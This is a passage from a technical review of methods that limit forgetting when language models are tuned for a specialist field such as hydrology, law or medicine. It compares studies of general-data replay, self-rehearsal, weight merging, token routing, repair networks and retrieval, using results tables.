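| Court opinions | 63% | 87% |
| Wikipedia | 51% | 76% |

Mixing in general data tends to help most when the domain text is very different from ordinary web pages. A hydrology collection of papers, laws and standards might be only moderately different.

The same percentage can lower the total by much less in a larger model. For the model with 1.27 billion weights and the same arXiv papers, the first term falls from 0.049 to 0.012, but E stays at 0.06, so the total falls only from 0.11 to 0.07. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to restarting training at a higher learning rate than pretraining ended with.

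Mixing in general text barely changed the loss on domain text, and sometimes improved it slightly when domain text was scarce. It also required very little general text, about 600,000 tokens in one run with a 1% share. With a smaller supply, though, long runs repeated the same general passages and overfitted to them. Variety seems to matter as well as quantity. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports noticeably less forgetting in an experiment with biographies when the same amount of replay covered more of the people.

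The formula predicts the general loss with an average error of 0.49% of the whole loss, not of the rise. On a loss of 3, that would be 0.015, which is more than the entire first term for the largest model with 1% mixing. A more serious limitation is that the study measured only how well the models predicted text. It shows that 1% of general data keeps a small model good at predicting web pages, but that amount may not be enough to keep a large model good at reasoning.

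### Larger models and real tests

In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both loss and test accuracy on models with up to 35 billion weights. They continued pretraining Nvidia's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on legal or German text, with about 12 billion tokens per run. The table shows the legal results. The last column is the average fall in accuracy over four groups of multiple-choice tests, covering knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages.

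| Model | General share | Loss on legal text | Rise in general loss | Fall in test accuracy, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-12B | 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| | 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| | 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| | 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 0.986 | 0.571 | 14.7 |
| | 10% | 0.988 | 0.075 | 7.0 |
| | 20% | 0.992 | 0.044 | 5.5 |
| | 50% | 1.015 | 0.016 | 3.7 |

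Mixing in general data looks much better when judged by loss than by test accuracy. In Nemotron, a 10% share of general data removed 77% of the rise in loss but only 45% of the fall in accuracy. In Qwen, the figures were 87% and 52%. Even when half the text was general, both models lost almost four points of accuracy. The 1% rule is therefore probably too optimistic for a team that cares about its model's abilities.

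However, mixing in a large share of general data reduced the improvement on legal text surprisingly little. The total number of tokens stayed the same, so a 50% share of general data halved the legal text, yet Nemotron kept 96% of its improvement on legal text and Qwen kept 93%.

The German runs support the idea that the proportional benefit of mixing doesn't depend on model size. Using general data for about a third of the text reduced the accuracy loss from 19.7 to 7.9 points in a Qwen model with four billion weights, from 10.8 to 3.9 in one with nine billion and from 9.1 to 4.4 in one with 35 billion. In Nemotron, it reduced the loss from 9.6 to 4.9 points with 12 billion weights and from 5.0 to 2.3 with 30 billion. Mixing removed between 49% and 64% of the loss, with no clear trend by size, though the two largest models use only about three billion of their weights for each token.

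These runs also compare a model's original pretraining data with borrowed data. The general text came from Nemotron's own pretraining collection and served as a substitute for Qwen's, which Alibaba hasn't published. At every share tested on both models, the text reduced the drop in accuracy by a larger fraction for Qwen than for Nemotron. Borrowed text can evidently help preserve accuracy if it is broad enough, and this collection includes mathematics, code and several languages. But borrowing makes prediction loss on the text a less trustworthy measure of forgetting. Qwen was worse than Nemotron at predicting this text to begin with, so it could lower its loss by learning the text while still forgetting other things.

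All the tests were multiple choice, and the team ran each setting once. They warn against reading anything into small differences.

Their own method is meant to avoid fixing the share of general data in advance. It scores each general passage by how much its loss has risen since training began, and each domain passage by its current loss minus the loss of a specialist model that has already learned the domain. Training then uses the highest-scoring half of the passages. For example, a general passage whose loss has risen from 2.0 to 2.3 scores 0.3, so it ranks above a legal passage that scores 0.2 because its loss is 1.5 and the specialist's is 1.3.

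In Nemotron's legal training, the rise in general loss was 43% smaller with this method than with a fixed 10% share of general text. But the method used 21% general text, and the rise was only 13% smaller than with a fixed 20% share. With borrowed data in Qwen's German training, accuracy fell by 6.1 points with the method and 5.2 points with a fixed share of similar size. The method also requires a specialist model and an extra scoring pass at every step. Trying two or three fixed shares on a small model looks like a reasonable alternative for a water agency.

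### WaterGPT's two trials

*WaterGPT* reports trials of mixing general data into both stages of training, using Qwen-7B and LoRA. The SFT trial added 500,000 general examples to about 100,000 on water, a ratio taken from an earlier specialist model called ChatHome. The continued pretraining trial mixed the water text with Wikipedia and was followed by SFT on the water examples alone.

| Training of Qwen-7B | EvalWater | C-Eval |
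| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.05 | 59.86 |
| SFT, water only | 69.65 | 54.96 |
| SFT, one part water to five parts general | 63.12 | 55.02 |
| Continued pretraining on water only, then SFT | 69.06 | 55.14 |
| Continued pretraining with Wikipedia, 1:1, then SFT | 70.30 | 57.03 |
| Continued pretraining with Wikipedia, 1:5, then SFT | 70.69 | 53.54 |

Mixing general data into SFT failed on these tests. It erased 86% of the hydrology gain and left C-Eval almost unchanged. Mixing it into continued pretraining helped slightly at 1:1. The paper reports that this version had the best scores on both tests, but the 1:5 version scored 0.39 points higher on EvalWater, a difference well within the margin of error. The 1:1 version's lead on C-Eval is clearer, at 1.9 points over no mixing and 3.5 over 1:5.

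The team used the 1:1 mix for WaterGPT itself, which still lost about eight points on C-Eval. They didn't train a version of that model without Wikipedia, so it's unclear how much further loss the mix prevented, if any.

One possible reason these results are so much worse than Apple's is that Bethune and colleagues replayed the original training data, while WaterGPT's team used general data from elsewhere. Thede and colleagues' results make this unlikely to be the whole reason, at least for pretraining text. But Wikipedia is a narrower substitute than Nemotron's collection, with little program code and few worked problems, which might be why adding more of it didn't help.

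The stage of training doesn't seem to be decisive either. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) used borrowed data in both SFT and continued pretraining of Llama 3.1 models with eight billion weights, and performance on the new task improved each time. In SFT on demonstrations of web browsing, borrowed chat examples raised accuracy by up to 4.5%. In continued pretraining on 200 million tokens of Basque, general web text raised accuracy on a Basque test by up to 2%.

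They also trained models with 150 million weights to measure how much domain data could be saved by mixing in general data. Without mixing, the models would have needed between 1.09 and 1.87 times as much domain data to reach the same loss, depending on the field. They suggest that general data steadies the first few steps of training and makes the model less likely to overfit a small domain set. Mixing helped most when the domain had been rare in pretraining, as dam standards may well be. It can't fully make up for that rarity, though. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models trained on the domain text early in pretraining kept their advantage at every replay setting tried.

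A more likely cause of the lost hydrology gain is the amount of general data. Kotha and Liang found that too much general data hurts, and that the best share varies by field. WaterGPT's small LoRA matrices had little capacity, and general examples outnumbered water examples by five to one. The WaterGPT paper doesn't report whether the mixed run was six times as long as the run on water data alone. If both runs had the same number of steps, the mixed run would have trained the model on each water example about once instead of six times, which alone could explain most of the drop.

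The lack of any gain on C-Eval may be due more to the test than to the mixed training data. General chat examples mainly train a model to follow instructions and write full answers, which C-Eval barely measures. The mixed version might therefore still have been much better at conversation than the version trained only on water data.

### When the original data are secret

Few developers publish the examples they used to turn a raw model into a chat model, but a team can start from a model whose developer does. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Nemotron's chat training data is public, so the Jupiter-N team could replay some of the original examples along with new ones written by the model. Teams that start from Llama or Qwen have to use examples from other sources or have the model write them.

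Ding and Wang had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write its own user requests. A chat model's training text includes a marker that opens the user's turn. Given only that marker, the model continues with a plausible request, probably similar to those it saw in training. Ding and Wang collected 100,000 requests this way. Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B each wrote three answers to every request. All three models then scored the nine answers, and the answer with the highest average score went into the training set.

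The study mixed these examples with medical questions and answers, and compared the result with mixes that used eight public instruction sets. The average in the table covers four general benchmarks, including IFEval and a set of hard mathematics problems.

| General data mixed with the medical data | Average | Hard mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, before training | 39.00 | 23.34 |
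| GenQA (worst public set) | 35.91 | 15.41 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 37.09 | 15.62 |
| Evol-Instruct (best public set) | 38.81 | 22.30 |
| Llama's requests, one answer by Llama | 38.81 | 23.11 |
| Llama's requests, best of three answers by Llama | 39.06 | 23.06 |
| Llama's requests, best of nine answers by three models | 39.21 | 23.29 |

The choice of borrowed data clearly matters, since some public sets lowered the model's score in hard mathematics by a third. The case for self-written data is weaker than the top score suggests, because the top-scoring version includes answers from two other strong models. The simplest version that used only Llama's writing tied with the best public set. Still, a team can't know in advance which public set will suit its model, and using self-written data avoids that choice.

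General examples made up 83% of Ding and Wang's mix, the same five-to-one ratio that sharply lowered WaterGPT's hydrology score. Their results tables contain no medical scores, so the models may have learned little medicine. The tables also include no run without general data. The learning rate was only 0.000001, and low rates reduce forgetting, so the models might have forgotten little even without the general data.

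Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fill most of these gaps in *InstructReplay*, a November study from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, though with smaller models. They used 9,600 short questions and answers to teach new facts to three models with three to four billion parameters. One set came from technical documents on energy and engineering, and the other from biomedical articles published after the models' release. Ordinary SFT lowered scores on four tests that require written answers by an average of 35 points, but lowered MMLU scores by only 0.4 points. They scored MMLU from the probabilities of the answer options.

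Much of the damage came from the models learning to write short answers, since the new answers they trained on averaged about 30 tokens. Their typical response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20, and their typical mathematics solution from 242 words to 42. When asked for a letter urging a friend to vote, one tuned model wrote a single sentence. This supports the suspicion that C-Eval could have missed both the harm from WaterGPT's training and the benefit of mixing in general data.

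In their method, the original model first answers 9,600 general requests. Each training batch then contains equal numbers of domain questions and these saved answers. At every token of a saved answer, the general loss is the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities and the new model's, so it is zero as long as the model hasn't changed. They also tried other material and other ways of using it:

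| What the model rehearsed | Average fall on five general benchmarks, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (ordinary SFT) | 28.1 |
| Its original probabilities on the domain answers | 20.6 |
| Text it wrote without any request | 9.2 |
| General requests with the dataset's answers | 7.5 |
| General requests with its own answers, as ordinary text | 3.1 |
| General requests with its own answers, matching probabilities | 2.4 |

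Shi and colleagues' method taught the models as much as ordinary SFT did, with gains of 15.5 and 15.2 points on questions about the new facts. The fourth and fifth rows give the fairest comparison between borrowed answers and the model's own, because the requests and the loss are the same. Forgetting was more than twice as great with borrowed answers, but they still prevented nearly three-quarters of the damage. The second row shows that holding the model to its old behaviour on domain questions does little to prevent forgetting elsewhere, so the rehearsal has to include the kinds of request that users will make.

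For raw text, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's own samples can also replace real pretraining data. In its smallest demonstration, a network with two million weights learned four tasks in sequence, all on three-digit numbers, and self-generated examples eliminated forgetting.

Training a model on its own answers preserves its mistakes and outdated rules along with its skills. A water agency should therefore keep requests about its own field out of the general set. Otherwise, the general set may include answers based on an old design standard while the domain data uses the new one.

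### Rewriting the domain answers

RAFT, Li and colleagues' method, leaves out general data and changes the domain training instead. First, the model rewrites each reference answer in its own words. A program then discards rewrites whose cosine similarity to the original is too low. Another model merges each remaining rewrite with the original answer, and several judges pick the best of a few attempts.

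In the second stage, the model trains on the merged answers and on its own attempts at the same questions. For each attempt, a copy of the original model, with the merged answer in its input, computes next-token probabilities at each point in the attempt, and training pulls the new model towards them. The program keeps adjusting the weight of this second loss so that both losses have about the same influence.

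| Average over five domains | Domain accuracy | General questions (MS-Bench) | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3-3B, base | 10.6 | 68.0 | 31.2 |
| After SFT | 12.8 | 61.5 | 24.9 |
| After RAFT | 17.2 | 66.8 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 7.3 | 46.0 | 51.2 |
| After SFT | 15.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 |
| After RAFT | 16.5 | 40.1 | 51.6 |
| Phi-4-mini, base | 11.6 | 52.5 | 55.5 |
| After SFT | 17.1 | 31.5 | 53.4 |
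| After RAFT | 21.6 | 43.2 | 53.9 |

RAFT did better than SFT in every column, but two of the three models still lost six to nine points on MS-Bench. The abstract's 23.2% improvement in domain accuracy is relative to low scores and amounts to about 3.4 points. Some of the domain tests also seem very short. The scores in business and industry are all consistent with a test of 81 questions, on which RAFT's lead over SFT with SmolLM3 would be two correct answers.

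Changing the answers helped even without the second stage. On legal questions, ordinary SFT lowered SmolLM3's IFEval score from 31.2 to 25.1, while SFT on the merged answers lowered it only to 28.3 and the full method only to 30.7. This fits the evidence that unfamiliar answers do more damage. A team could adopt the first stage alone with ordinary training software.

In *InstructReplay*, Shi and colleagues later tested RAFT against their own method, in which models rehearse their own answers to general requests. They used more training questions and a wider range of general tests. RAFT taught the models slightly more (a gain of 16.2 points), but it reduced their general ability by 14.0 points, compared with 2.4 for rehearsal. All three researchers had also worked on RAFT, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times the low rate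 that Lin and colleagues recommend, and a lower rate might have narrowed the gap.

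## Trials of merging, routing and retrieval

General data can only be mixed in during training. An agency that has already tuned a model, or downloaded a tuned one, can blend the tuned weights with the original ones, or keep both models and combine their output. Another option is to skip tuning and use a general model with retrieval.

### Blending weights

The simplest kind of model merging uses one formula:

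merged weights = base weights + λ × (tuned weights − base weights)

The result is the base model when λ is 0 and the tuned model when λ is 1. Crisostomi (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, calls the difference in brackets a task vector and shows that, under standard assumptions, it behaves like a training gradient. Lowering λ is therefore a little like redoing the tuning with smaller steps. Merging needs no data or further training. It is even easier with LoRA, because the change is BA and the model can compute with W + λBA.

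A hypothetical model with one weight, *w*, illustrates why a value between 0 and 1 can keep most of both skills. The weight is 0 before tuning and 1 afterwards. The domain loss is (*w* − 1)² and the general loss is *w*².

| λ | Share of domain gain kept | Share of general damage avoided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 44% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

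Both losses are curved, so the first half of the move brings three-quarters of the domain gain and only a quarter of the damage. Real models have billions of weights, and the loss can rise midway between two of them, making the blend worse than either. Blending also shrinks every change by the same factor, whereas mixing in general data can cancel a harmful change without affecting a useful one.

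### Finance and medicine

Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested the formula in *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, presented at LREC in 2026. They took three public models that other groups had made by continuing to pretrain Llama-3-8B on finance, mathematics or Japanese. They merged each with the base model at nine values of λ and scored the merged models on 18 financial tasks. The base model scored 24.88.

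| Specialist | Alone | Merged with base | Best λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 35.89 | 36.50 | 0.7 |
| Mathematics | 23.85 | 27.43 | 0.6 |
| Japanese | 25.29 | 26.00 | 0.8 |

Ueda and colleagues conclude that merging recovers general knowledge lost in continued pretraining. The mathematics model is the best evidence, since it started below the base model and ended 2.5 points above it. But all 18 tasks were financial, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not evaluate general abilities. The results therefore show only that merging recovers skills used in financial tasks. The team also chose λ using the same tasks on which it reports results, which could account for the finance model's gain of 0.61 points.

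Merging the finance and mathematics blends raised the score to 38.92. On a question about the change in an investment figure from −46 to 20, the finance blend read the wrong number from the table and the mathematics blend went off topic, but the combined model correctly answered 66. On another question, the mathematics blend was right, but the combined model added an unnecessary step that made its answer wrong. Adding the Japanese model lowered the score to 37.82 with this formula. With the worst of three merging methods, the score fell to 24.86, no better than the base model's.

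The clinical study did measure a general ability. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) merged GatorTronLlama with Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. The University of Florida had made GatorTronLlama by training the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 282 billion tokens of medical papers, guidelines and patients' notes. The best results came from SLERP, a method that moves from one model to the other along an arc so that the weights don't shrink on average partway between them.

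| Model | Medical tests | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GatorTronLlama | 68.96 | 22.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.45 | 52.53 |
| Merged, 70% of the way to the chat model | 69.69 | 51.66 |

The merged model follows instructions almost as well as the chat model and scores slightly higher on medicine than either of the two models it combines. A blend 40% of the way between them scored 70.39 on the medical tests. Making nine merged models took 40 minutes on one processor, compared with 18 hours and 20 minutes for supervised fine-tuning on about 410,000 medical instructions.

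GatorTronLlama was built on a raw model without Meta's chat training, so its low IFEval score probably reflects a skill it had never learned, which merging then supplied, rather than the forgetting Lyu and colleagues describe. Merging also put little expertise at risk, because GatorTronLlama was only half a point ahead of the chat model on medicine. A hydrology model with a 16-point advantage would be a harder test. Still, the clinical results make it more plausible that merging restored Hammer's general abilities, as Yu and colleagues claim.

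The SLERP blend was also a good starting point for more tuning. After supervised fine-tuning on five clinical writing tasks, it scored highest on all five. On summaries of chest X-ray reports, it did as well with 64 examples as GatorTronLlama did with 256. A plain linear blend scored below GatorTronLlama on two of the five tasks.

### Why a blend can beat the specialist

In both studies, some blends beat the specialist in its own field. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Hao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, investigated this effect. The researchers tuned three raw models on Dolly, a set of general instructions, and had GPT-4 score the models' answers to 80 conversational questions, with a maximum score of ten.

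| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SFT | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| SFT with a penalty on large weights | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| The penalised model blended with its base | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |

Their explanation is that tuning picks up accidents of the training set along with the real pattern. Suppose the ideal change to a weight is 1, and tuning arrives at 1 plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected squared error of a blend is then

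(1 − λ)² + 0.25λ²

The first part is the error from moving too little (bias), and the second is the error from noise (variance). The tuned model's error is 0.25, while a blend with λ at 0.8 has an error of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. In this example, some value of λ below 1 always gives a lower error than full tuning unless the noise is zero.

The gains in the table are small, between 0.12 and 0.29 points, and the test had only 80 questions. But a second kind of penalty gave the same ordering in all three models, so the effect is probably real. It should be larger in models that have overfitted, such as Kizilkaya and colleagues' 32-billion-weight hydrology model. Testing this would not require retraining that model.

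### When merging fails

Merging two specialists is riskier. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, averaged the weight changes that distinguish the mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B from the base model. The specialists had mean scores of 61.5 and 64.8 on six general tests, while the merged model's mean was 49.5. On the mathematics test GSM8K, both specialists scored above 80 and the merged model scored 22.

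The trouble comes from specialists that change the same weight in different ways. If one raises a weight by 0.4 and the other lowers it by 0.2, the average is a rise of 0.1, which suits neither. Lee and colleagues measure the disagreement, *I*, as the average squared change minus the square of the average change. Here that is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. They then estimate the disturbance to the merged model:

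disturbance = *c* × √(*I* / *K*)

*K* is the number of specialists and *c* is the strength of the merge. Calculating the disagreement for a model of this size takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor. Seven of 22 merges performed far below the base model. A threshold on the disturbance flagged five of those seven, with no false alarms. The team then predicted the outcomes of 14 more merges in advance and got 12 right.

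Longer domain training makes a later merge riskier. The estimated disturbance for a pair of models trained on Japanese web pages and biomedical abstracts grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so four times as much text would roughly double it. A higher learning rate made each model better in its own field but pushed the pair over the threshold.

Lee and colleagues also propose a method for repairing failed merges, PRISM, which discards most changes that are small relative to the disagreement. It raised the failed merge's average score from 49.5 to 67.8. On a set of hard mathematics problems, however, the repaired model scored 30.2, compared with 53.6 for the mathematics specialist. PRISM mainly restores a failed merge to about the level of the base model, and much of the specialist's skill is lost.

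The cause of these collapses is still in dispute. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that some combinations of tasks fail under every merging method. They link this to clashes between the models' internal representations and report almost no correlation with conflicts between weights. Yet Lee and colleagues' measure predicts well using only weights. The difference may lie in what each team measured. Lee and colleagues also found that counting opposite signs alone gave predictions in the wrong direction, whereas their own measure accounts for the size of the changes.

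Merging a tuned model with its own base involves only one set of changes, so it cannot conflict with another. The merged model still needs testing on tasks that combine the field with general skills. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), the reported gains of many merging methods shrink or disappear on such tests.

### Switching between two models

A merged model uses one compromise set of weights for every token. In *CPR for LLMs*, Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026) instead keep both the base model and the tuned model and choose between them token by token.

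They first run both models over the domain training text. Where the base model's top choice is wrong and the tuned model's is right, they mark a critical point. A small network, the router, then learns to predict these points from the base model's internal state. While the system writes, the router gives each token a probability *p* that it needs the specialist, and the program averages this with its previous value:

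new *m* = 0.5 × old *m* + 0.5 × *p*

If *m* is below 0.35, the base model generates the token, and if it is above 0.65, the tuned model does. In between, the program mixes their probabilities. For example, if *m* is 0.2 and the next token has a *p* of 0.9, *m* rises to 0.55. If the base model then gives the number "12" a probability of 20% and the tuned model gives it 80%, the mixture gives it 0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 80%, or 53%. In mathematics problems, the router mostly used the tuned model for numbers and arithmetic signs and the base model for connecting words.

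| Model and field | Domain: base | SFT | CPR | General: base | SFT | CPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma3-4B, mathematics | 40.8 | 53.3 | 56.1 | 59.2 | 52.5 | 61.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 38.3 | 54.9 | 60.4 | 63.4 | 48.9 | 62.8 |
| Gemma3-4B, medicine | 40.1 | 52.0 | 53.4 | 59.2 | 55.8 | 61.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, medicine | 54.3 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 63.4 | 56.9 | 64.4 |

These are very good results, but on the test closest to its medical training data, Gemma scored 66.8% with CPR and 75.7% after SFT. CPR had the higher average because it did better on two less familiar medical exams. It also lost more specialist performance when the specialist model was much stronger than its base. With a public mathematics model, CPR lowered the mathematics score from 85.4 to 73.0, though it brought the general score back up from 45.2 to 64.1.

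Ki and colleagues also tested Diao and colleagues' entropy method, which had reduced forgetting in every one of Diao and colleagues' own trials. In Ki and colleagues' tests, it caused more forgetting than ordinary SFT in three of the four settings. This is a reason to wait for independent tests of the other training methods too, including CPR.

CPR called the specialist for about a third of tokens and took 1.40 to 1.44 times as long as the specialist alone. Running both models at every step and averaging their probabilities took about twice as long, but it required no router training and came close to CPR's results in the two Gemma settings. Both approaches need enough memory for two models, which could rule them out on the modest machines that small models are chosen for.

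### Showing the base model the specialist's answer

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses two models together without a router or access to any weights. The tuned model answers first. The model it was tuned from then receives the question, this answer and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply.

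They tested 19 pairs of models in mathematics, coding and estimating the nutrients in a meal:

| Test | Parent | Tuned | Parent shown the tuned answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (%) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| IFEval, mathematics models (%) | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Programming problems (%) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval, coding models (%) | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Nutrition estimates, average error | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
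| Replying in the user's language (%) | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Recognising that a request isn't about food (%) | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

SFT lowered the general scores by 33.2 points on average, far more than the eight points WaterGPT lost on C-Eval. The last two rows raise that average considerably, and without them it is about 24 points. The nutrition models had learned to give nutrient values in English whatever the request, and one replied to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate figure. Showing the parent model the tuned model's answer reduced the loss to about two points and kept 92% of the gains from tuning.

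The method also worked when one question needed both abilities. On mathematics problems with formatting rules, the tuned models solved 65.0% but followed the rules only 21.3% of the time. When the parent wrote the final reply, 64.0% were solved and the rules were followed 45.8% of the time. When the parent saw its own first answer instead, its error on nutrition stayed at 36.6, so a second try alone doesn't explain the improvement.

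A tuned model can also be combined with a model other than its parent. The average nutrition error was 17.44 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 16.46 for a tuned Qwen3-4B. When Gemini was shown Qwen's answers, its error fell to 14.08. A water office could combine its own small model with a commercial one in this way, if it is allowed to send the questions outside the office.

This approach requires two full answers to every question, one after the other. The parent model may also miss some of the specialist's errors, a risk these tests don't capture well. It can often detect a mistake in a calculation, but if it wasn't trained on a dam standard, it is unlikely to detect that the specialist has quoted the wrong clause.

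### Adding a repair network

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave the tuned model as it is in *HyperRepair* and attach a small network to it. This network reads the tuned model's internal state and adds a correction just before the model chooses a token:

repaired state = tuned state + gate × correction

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. Training pushes it towards 1 for general requests and towards 0 for requests in the model's field, which the tuned model then answers as before. A second network generates the repair network from a "fingerprint", a record of how tuning changed the model's internal activity on 150 general prompts. Repairing another model from the same base therefore requires no training or domain data.

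The main test covered six models tuned with LoRA for legal classification, recognising commands or reading comprehension. The repaired models kept 99.5% of their domain score and reached 93.4% of their base models' general score. That second figure sounds better than it is, because the tuned models were already at about 82% before the repair. HyperRepair recovered roughly three-fifths of what they had lost, and the recovery was uneven:

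| Average over three tuned models | Base | Tuned | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 12 tests with a choice of answers | 65.8 | 61.9 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three tests of written mathematics and code | 53.1 | 22.2 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 12 tests with a choice of answers | 62.7 | 55.1 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three tests of written mathematics and code | 34.7 | 5.8 | 17.2 |

Tuning damaged written answers most, and Llama still scored only half its original level on them after the repair. Qwen finished with higher scores than its base model on the choice tests, perhaps because the repair networks were trained on labelled general examples.

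The repair network adds only about 0.13% to the number of weights, so it needs much less memory than a second model, though it has to run for every token. Preparation takes more work, because for each base model the team had to tune nine models and train a repair network for each before it could train the network that generates new repair networks. A company that hosts hundreds of tuned models could spread that work across them, but a single water agency would do better to train one repair network directly.

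### Looking things up

Retrieval leaves the answering model's weights unchanged, so the model does not forget what it learned in training. A program splits the field's documents into passages. For each question, an embedding model finds the most similar passages, and the program adds them to the prompt. If a ministry revises a standard, the agency replaces the file. Staff can also check the passages used for an answer.

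In hydrology, Sajja and colleagues tuned the search step instead of the model that writes the answers. They trained embedding models, called HydroEmbed, on hydrology questions to match each question with the passage that answers it, and left OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the answers, unchanged. The specialised search helped most with fill-in-the-blank and open questions, where the right technical term matters. Tuning may also have made HydroEmbed worse at finding passages on other subjects, but an office can keep a general search model for those.

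Yasuno (2026) compared retrieval with tuning in *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs*, using 100 questions on Japan's technical standards for rivers and sediment control, which cover levees, dams and landslide works. Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored each answer from 0 to 3.

| System | Average mark | Answers marked 0 or 1 | Seconds per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
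| General model, 20 billion weights | 2.29 | 28% | 42.2 |
| The same model with retrieval | 2.62 | 13% | 31.1 |
| Tuned model, 8 billion weights | 2.92 | 0% | 14.2 |

Tuning used 715 question-answer pairs and took under half an hour on one consumer graphics card. The tuned model's lead over retrieval is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that tuning is better in general. The retrieval system searched a hand-made graph of 200 entries and 268 links, such as "this type of dam requires this calculation", which is closer to an annotated table of contents than to the standards themselves. The two systems also used different models, and Yasuno didn't test the smaller model untuned or combined with retrieval.

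The marking may also be unreliable. The small model outscored the 20-billion-weight model that, with help from the graph, wrote its training pairs. The small model's answers averaged 284 characters and the retrieval system's 2,452, and the judge may have scored short, confident answers higher. As the paper describes it, the judge had a marking scheme but no reference answers, so it may have missed wrong numbers in fluent replies. Yasuno discusses three questions on which the plain 20-billion-weight model beat the tuned one, and all three asked for a specific figure or threshold.

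Results from other fields differ. *MCERF* (2026) tested models on finding and quoting rules from an engineering rulebook. A retrieval system built on GPT-4o scored 0.61, and tuning GPT-4o on question-answer pairs from the rulebook raised this to 0.86. GPT-4o with all the rules in its prompt scored 0.88, and newer GPT-5 models reached 0.93. The paper attributes the gain from tuning partly to learning the exact format the benchmark requires.

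*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tests a general and a tuned model, both with four billion parameters, with and without retrieval from medical textbooks, a design the river study lacked. On a licensing exam, the tuned model did significantly better, and retrieval didn't significantly help either model. In contrast, *Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models for Polymer-Composite Additive Manufacturing* (2026) found retrieval much more effective than tuning in a branch of 3D printing. That team tuned its model on raw text, without questions and answers, and acknowledges this as a weakness of the comparison.

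Much of the disagreement probably comes from how well each team carried out the method that lost. Tuning worked well with question-answer pairs but badly with raw text. Retrieval did badly when it searched an outline, while giving GPT-4o every rule worked slightly better than tuning it. The type of question also matters. A textbook passage may add little when a model has to reason from symptoms to a diagnosis, as in a medical exam. But the required height of a levee is stated in a single clause, which a model doesn't need to remember if it can read the current version.
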